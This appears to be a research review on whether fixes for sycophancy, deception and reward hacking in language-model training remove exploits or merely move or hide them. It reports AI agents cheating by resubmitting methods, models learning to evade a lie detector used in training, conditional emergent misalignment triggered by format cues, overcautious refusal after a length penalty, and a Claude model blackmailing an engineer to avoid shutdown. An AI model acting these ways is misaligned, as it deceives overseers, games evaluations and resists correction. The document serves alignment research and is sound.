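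For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it. After an automated monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate evaluator scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents shared their findings. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on the benchmarks. The evaluator also disqualified any method that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, maths or following instructions.

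The score was the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that a method closed, combined across benchmarks. If a model resisted users' false beliefs half the time, closing 26% of the gap would raise that to 63%. An earlier version of the study, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gives the best score for each failure:

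| Failure | Model | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Qwen3.5-2B | 96% |
| Deception: stating something the model represents as false when under pressure | Gemma-2-2B | 82% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Olmo-3-7B | 39% |
| Sycophancy: giving in to a user's stated belief | Qwen3.5-2B | 26% |

Sycophancy had the lowest score of the ten failures. Almost every method the agents proposed for it trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Experienced human researchers also found it hard, and the best of their four ideas closed only 12% of the gap. They had up to eight hours for each idea and could not revise it, whereas the agents tried 221 methods on sycophancy alone.

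Picking the best of so many attempts inflates the score, because some do well by luck. Chen and colleagues checked for this with a benchmark that the agents never saw, and the top method beat the original model on it for all ten failures. The chosen methods also worked on larger models, and they helped with almost every failure in conversations where another AI system tried to provoke it. When agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. The agents sometimes cheated, for example by resubmitting the same method to get another chance at a high score, but the monitor flagged only 2.4% of attempts, and none of the reported methods came from flagged attempts.

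In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It took about 60 hours and 2,400 examples to close 65% of the gap across all ten failures, while the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training closed 72%. This suggests that the approach is not limited to small models. However, Sonnet 5 optimised for the same kind of audit that produced the score, and nobody tested whether the improvement would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

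The agents did not need to know whether a failure came from human ratings, fine-tuning data or pretraining, so the approach is useful against sycophancy that arose before preference training. An agreement penalty leaves that sycophancy in place. But the approach requires a good benchmark for each failure, so it can't find blind spots that nobody knows how to measure.

### The methods compared

The table rates the evidence that each method reduces the exploit it targets. It does not cover side effects on other exploits.

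| Where it acts | Method | Exploit | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Search results and quotations without a verdict | Factual errors that raters miss | Moderate: raters became more accurate, but the benefit faded and nobody trained a model |
| Ratings | Candidate answers or steps written by a model | Errors in many kinds of task | Mostly negative: raters caught fewer of the model's errors |
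| Ratings | Rating after simulated consequences | False claims in advice | Strong for shopping, including tests with people; weak for sycophancy |
| Reward model | Removing a direction from its activity | Length and hedging | Good for reward models, with no trained policy; fails for sycophancy |
| Reward model | Fixing neurons at their median activity | Formatting | Weak to moderate: small gains in trained models, judged by GPT-4 |
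| Optimisation | Minimal agreement penalty | Growth in agreement with false beliefs | Proved in theory, but untested in training |
| Optimisation | Separate rewards for pressure and evidence | Deference to a user's suggested answer | Moderate: consistent gains in five models, alongside some unreliable measurements |
| Grading | Credit for admitting uncertainty | Overconfidence | Sound in theory, with little direct evidence from training |
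| Grading | Complete automatic tests | Convincing but wrong programs | Good: one controlled comparison with ten human evaluators |
| Fine-tuning | Methods found by AI agents | Deception | Good on small models, including unseen tests |
| Fine-tuning | Methods found by AI agents | Sycophancy and concealed uncertainty | Good evidence of a modest improvement on small models |

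## How can one tell that an exploit is gone and not moved or hidden?

Suppose a developer changes the reward to stop a model flattering users, and the model's score on a flattery test falls by half. Any of four things could have happened:

- Removed: the model flatters less wherever people use it, and nothing else got worse.
- Moved: the model flatters less but relies more on another exploit, such as sounding certain.
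- Confined: the model still flatters users in contexts that the test leaves out.
- No longer visible: the model flatters as much as before, in a form that the test does not recognise.

The test score alone cannot distinguish these cases, and most published fixes come with little other evidence.

### A length penalty that made answers less accurate

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, studied how exploits move from one feature to another, which they call bias substitution. Features that raise the reward tend to correlate, so a model that can no longer gain from one may gain from another.

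They demonstrated it by training Llama 3.2 3B, a small chat model from Meta, with GRPO on general prompts. Skywork-Llama-8B supplied the reward, and they subtracted a penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. They trained four models at each penalty level. They then asked each model trivia questions with known answers and had it state the probability that its answer was right.

| | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
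|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on trivia | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence on trivia | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error (percentage points) | 26 | 25 | 30 | 41 |
| Correct answers abandoned when challenged | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at about their starting levels, so the penalty, rather than RLHF in general, caused the harm.

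The table is weaker evidence that the pressure moved to confidence. Stated confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by 15, so lost accuracy explains most of the extra calibration error. Lamparth and colleagues suspect that the penalty discouraged hedging, which adds words and which reward models already score lower. They did not measure whether the trained models earned more reward by sounding confident or whether the models refused more questions. The accuracy estimate at the highest penalty is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 29% to 52%.

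The replacement exploit may differ from case to case. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Miao and colleagues that applied the same kind of penalty with other models and a different reward model. Those models became overcautious and refused too much, though the study showed this with examples and did not measure it against unpenalised models.

### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the question

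Developers often test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses. The policy then writes new responses during training, and the direction in which it changes depends on how features correlate in those responses.

A simplified case shows why. Suppose the reward is the sum of a response's length, confidence and quality, and the developer wants only quality. If these features follow a normal distribution over the starting model's responses, reweighting by exp(βr) shifts the average of each feature by β times its covariance with the reward. Deleting length from the reward takes away length's part of that shift, so compared with training on the uncorrected reward,

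change in a feature's average = −β × Cov(length, feature)

If the starting model hedges more in its longer answers, length and confidence covary negatively, and deleting length makes the trained model more confident. If its longer answers are also better, quality falls. The table gives illustrative numbers for four possible starting models at β = 1.

| Cov(length, confidence) | Cov(length, quality) | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
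|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Bias removed |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Bias moved, with a net gain |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Bias moved, with a net loss |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Nothing moved, but quality fell |

Lamparth and colleagues use four starting models of this kind in their proof. The reward model, the correction and the test set are the same for all four, so any score calculated from the test set is also the same, even if the developer knows the true quality of every test response. Adding features or harder examples to the test set does not help, because the missing information is about the model the developer will train.

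As a partial exception, a developer who knows β can estimate what training would produce by taking test responses from the starting model and weighting them by exp(βr). The estimate is poor when training favours responses that the starting model rarely writes.

Despite the proof, fixed tests can help a developer choose between reward models, though they cannot certify that a fix worked. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment with ten reward models in which accuracy on a standard benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N results and 0.61 with PPO results, as scored by other reward models.

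Tests that only check rankings also can't detect a correction that shrinks every reward gap by the same proportion. Halving every gap, for example, would leave the rankings unchanged, but the policy would train as if the developer had halved β. In the earlier example of a base model that agrees with false beliefs 30% of the time, agreement at β = 5 would fall from 76% to 54%. The developer might think the correction had reduced the bias, when it had only weakened all of the training, including the training that improves the model. Reporting the spread of reward scores before and after a correction would show whether the gaps had shrunk.

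Lamparth and colleagues retested a length correction that Huang and colleagues published in 2025. Across pooled responses to many prompts, the correction reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N compares responses to the same prompt, and among those responses the correlation's average size rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Three of the five reward models switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones.

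In best-of-64 selection on GSM8K's maths problems, accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9% with AllenAI-Llama-8B but changed by less than one point with the other four reward models. Lamparth and Fein also helped develop a rival correction, which did better on average in the same comparison. They left Huang and colleagues' method at its default setting, so tuning might have improved its results.

### What thirty published methods measured

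Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference training. None came with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it:

- Five made results worse in at least one setting, two of them only in the team's own retests.
- Twelve improved some measure of quality in the outputs of trained or selected models, but did not adequately track other exploits.
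- Thirteen did not measure or isolate the effect on output quality.

Balancing preference data by length is one of the five. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, it improved answers on Stack, but on RLCD simulated judges preferred the new policy only 44% of the time. Balancing had barely reduced the link between length and reward on RLCD, so overcorrecting for length probably doesn't explain the result, and nobody measured what else had changed.

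No study in the review measured stated confidence in the corrected policy's outputs, although greater confidence is a likely substitute for length after a length correction. The methods may still have worked. It is also hard to show that an exploit is gone and not replaced, because developers can only rule out substitution among the exploits they measure, and nobody has a complete list.

### Exploits that appear only in some contexts

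Tracking more exploits would not help if the test prompts never trigger the one that remains. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen with emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad behaviour in one narrow area also behaves badly in unrelated ones.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful chat responses, then asked it eight open-ended questions that had nothing to do with code, such as how to make money quickly. Fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When they added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, 22.3% were misaligned. The corresponding figure for GPT-4.1 was 31.2%. With that instruction, the models gave harmful advice and endorsed extreme views on subjects unrelated to the insecure code.

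GPT-4o gave almost no bad answers to the standard questions even when insecure code made up 90% of the training mixture, because the chat examples had mostly taught it when to behave well.

The cue can be a topic as well as a format. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were dangerous fish recipes and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Its accuracy on a standard truthfulness test did not fall.

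Training on good examples after the bad ones worked better than mixing the two. A GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful chat examples gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the coding prompt. That was a large improvement, even though it was about ten times the model's rate without the prompt.

More realistic training left more misalignment in place. MacDiarmid and colleagues gave chat-based safety training to models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. According to Dubiński and colleagues, misalignment then disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

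These experiments did not use human ratings, and the researchers chose the bad examples, but ratings can produce the same pattern. Williams and colleagues' simulated therapy chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour only in users it could identify as susceptible, and it passed standard sycophancy tests. A developer who knows which conversations rewarded an exploit can write test prompts that resemble them. Otherwise, guessing the right cue could be very hard.

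### Inoculation prompting confines a behaviour on purpose

In inoculation prompting, developers tell a model during training that an unwanted behaviour is acceptable there, to keep it from spreading to other settings. They accept that the model may continue the behaviour in training, so the method should be judged by how well it prevents that spread.

Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and included hints about how to cheat in the instructions. For some training runs, they added that cheating counted as aligned behaviour in this case. Models learned to cheat almost every time with or without this addition. On ten measures of wider misbehaviour, including deceiving users and framing a colleague, models trained with the addition scored about the same as models that never learned to cheat. Models that learned to cheat without it became clearly more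 misaligned.

MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that inoculation reduced the spread of misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. But Golechha, Black and Bloom found no measurable benefit in their replication with other open models, and the prompt that invited the model to cheat produced the highest average misalignment. They saw little misalignment with any prompt in most of their tests, and the margins of error were wide, so they agreed with a reader that the result supports few conclusions.

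Dubiński and colleagues tested whether the containment holds when the prompt's wording changes. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with an instruction describing the assistant as malicious. The model behaved well on the standard questions when given no instruction, but it became misaligned when given harmless ones, such as an instruction to be truth-seeking. GPT-4.1 without this training and a version trained on secure code did not become misaligned in the same ways.

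In a related test, they trained models on examples that could lead them to adopt Hitler's persona, and inoculated some of the models with an instruction about playing unexpected characters. Without the instruction, the inoculated models rarely claimed to be Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. Repeating the instruction raised the inoculated models' rate to close to 100%. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in some models. The persona returned much less often with a second inoculation prompt, so the result depends on the prompt's wording.

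The training method seems to explain part of the disagreement with Anthropic's results. Anthropic's model learned from its own responses, as models do in reinforcement learning, and those responses included written reasoning. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own inoculated responses, repeating the exact inoculation prompt produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's responses. Prompts that only resembled it no longer had an effect. In a similar experiment with the open model DeepSeek-V3.1, training on responses that included written reasoning reduced the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%.

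The behaviours studied in these experiments were cheating on code, writing insecure code, adopting an unwanted persona and giving deliberately wrong answers. For flattery, a developer would have to check whether ordinary requests for encouragement are similar enough to the inoculation prompt to bring the flattery back.

### When the test becomes part of training

A test can also lose its value because training uses it. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) examines this with a lie detector that helps raters label preference data. The detector determines which responses go to careful, more expensive reviewers. The paper assumes that these reviewers prefer the truth, while hurried raters prefer a lie they don't notice to the truth.

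Each of the 65,000 examples in the dataset contains background information, a question about it, and one truthful and one deceptive answer. In one example, an executive asks an app's assistant whether anything unusual has happened, and the background says that a content filter failed. A response counts as deceptive if it contradicts the background. This makes deception easy to establish, but a response can count as deceptive even if the model does not represent it as false.

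The researchers trained the detector, which reads a model's internal activity, on 5% of the examples. For the rest, they simulated the raters' choices by assigning a reward of 1 to the truth, 2 to a lie the detector missed, and −1 to a lie it caught. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the simulated raters choose a missed lie over the truth about 73% of the time. The researchers then trained models on these choices with GRPO or DPO. GPT-4o judged whether the models' new answers were deceptive, and it agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

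The models became mostly honest under some conditions, even though training could still reward a lie. With GRPO, an accurate detector was enough. When the detector caught 95% of lies, the trained model was deceptive in 8% of its responses. A strong KL penalty also helped, because the starting model was honest. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, strengthening the penalty brought deception close to zero. DPO depended less on detector accuracy. It kept deception below 25% at realistic levels of accuracy, probably because it does not sample new responses from the model during training.

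In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, GRPO could produce models that were deceptive in more than 85% of responses when the lie detector was weaker and the KL penalty modest. In those cases, a good score from the detector used in training was not evidence that the model was honest. They therefore advise developers to keep a second monitor that is never used in training.

These conditions may be hard to meet in leading models. In the experiments, the starting models had already learned to be honest, and the detector's training examples closely matched the rest of the data. The simulated raters also judged only honesty, whereas real raters reward many qualities at once. Recent training methods for reasoning models often use weak KL penalties. Penalising what a model writes in its reasoning carries a similar risk, because the behaviour may continue without appearing in the reasoning.

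### Passing a test without a wider change

A test can also mislead when there is no monitor in training. Jose and Stastny tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating on tests as compatible with good behaviour. The model appeared to adopt this view. It expressed it when asked, applied it to related problems, defended it in debates and judged its own cheating more favourably.

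The model then learned to cheat through reinforcement learning and became more broadly misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across training runs, while those models scored 0.25 to 0.36. The tests of belief had measured what the model said about cheating, which did not predict how it would generalise from learning to cheat.

The same method did work when used to create a new association. Models trained on documents that linked cheating with a preference for judging actions by their consequences showed that preference after they learned to cheat. The researchers think the inoculation failed because the model already associated cheating with wrongdoing, though they tested only one base model and one set of coding tasks.

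*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports a simpler version of the problem at Anthropic. Earlier Claude models had sometimes misbehaved in tests that used fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on similar dilemmas improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although the training material looked quite different from the test. A good score is stronger evidence that the misbehaviour is gone when the training examples do not resemble the test.

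### Checking one sycophancy fix

Papadatos and Freedman (2024) penalized sycophancy by subtracting an amount from the reward that depended on a probe, a simple classifier that takes the reward model's internal activity as input.

According to Lamparth and colleagues, the test used best-of-N sampling with up to 32 responses, and GPT-4 rated the sycophancy of the chosen feedback on 300 poems. With one reward model, sycophancy rose with N under the original reward but fell with N when the probe-based penalty was added. With another, sycophancy already fell under the original reward, and the penalty reduced it further. This is good evidence that the penalty reduces sycophancy, because GPT-4's judgement was separate from the probe. But the test did not measure the quality of the feedback or any other exploit.

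A developer could train several copies of one model with the penalty and several without it, keeping everything else the same, and sample new responses from all of them. Repeating this with a different starting model would show whether the result depends on the first one. The table gives invented results for this test.

| Measure | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees when the user is wrong, standard questions | 40% | 15% |
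| Agrees when the user is right, standard questions | 95% | 75% |
| Stated confidence, standard questions | 80% | 88% |
| Agrees when the user is wrong, conversations like those in training | 50% | 45% |
| Wrong answers that human evaluators accept | 40% | 48% |

The usual test would measure only the first row, a fall of 25 percentage points. Using questions with known answers makes it possible to measure the second row too. A response is correct if it agrees with a user who is right or disagrees with one who is wrong. If users are right half the time, the penalty raises accuracy from 77.5% to 80%. If they are right 80% of the time, it lowers accuracy from 88% to 77%. The penalty has made the model less sycophantic but also more likely to disagree with users who are right, so whether it is an improvement depends on how often users are right.

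With users right half the time, the gap between average confidence and accuracy grows from 2.5 points to 8, which suggests that part of the problem has moved. The developer should also track length, refusals, formatting and invented details. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit users whom the forum had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the user were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after allowing for differences between models and posts. A penalty on agreement might therefore lengthen responses, though this correlation does not show that it would.

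The fourth row suggests that the fix works mostly on standard questions. The conversations in this test should resemble those in which the original model earned reward for flattery, such as long exchanges about a relationship. The test also needs many conversations, because if none of 100 responses is sycophantic, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. With 800 responses, that limit falls to about 0.4%.

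The people in the last row played no part in training. As in Wen and colleagues' experiment, they judge only questions that both versions of the model got wrong. Here the fix reduced the number of wrong answers that agree with the user but made the remaining mistakes more convincing. The probe's score could not have shown this, because training had optimised against it.

The developer could then repeat the training with weaker penalties. If any of them improves accuracy, the original penalty was too strong. If none does, the probe is probably removing information about correctness along with sycophancy, as Fein and colleagues found when they tried to remove agreement from reward models.

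Choosing between versions by their test scores also makes the winner's score less reliable. If 20 equally good versions each get a score with a standard error of two points, the best will look almost four points better than average by luck. The developer should therefore choose a version using some of the measures and save at least one other for a single final check.

Later training can undo a fix, so the developer has to rerun the check on the model that people will use. Even then, the result is only indirect evidence. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes the company's own audits as only proxies for real-world misbehaviour.
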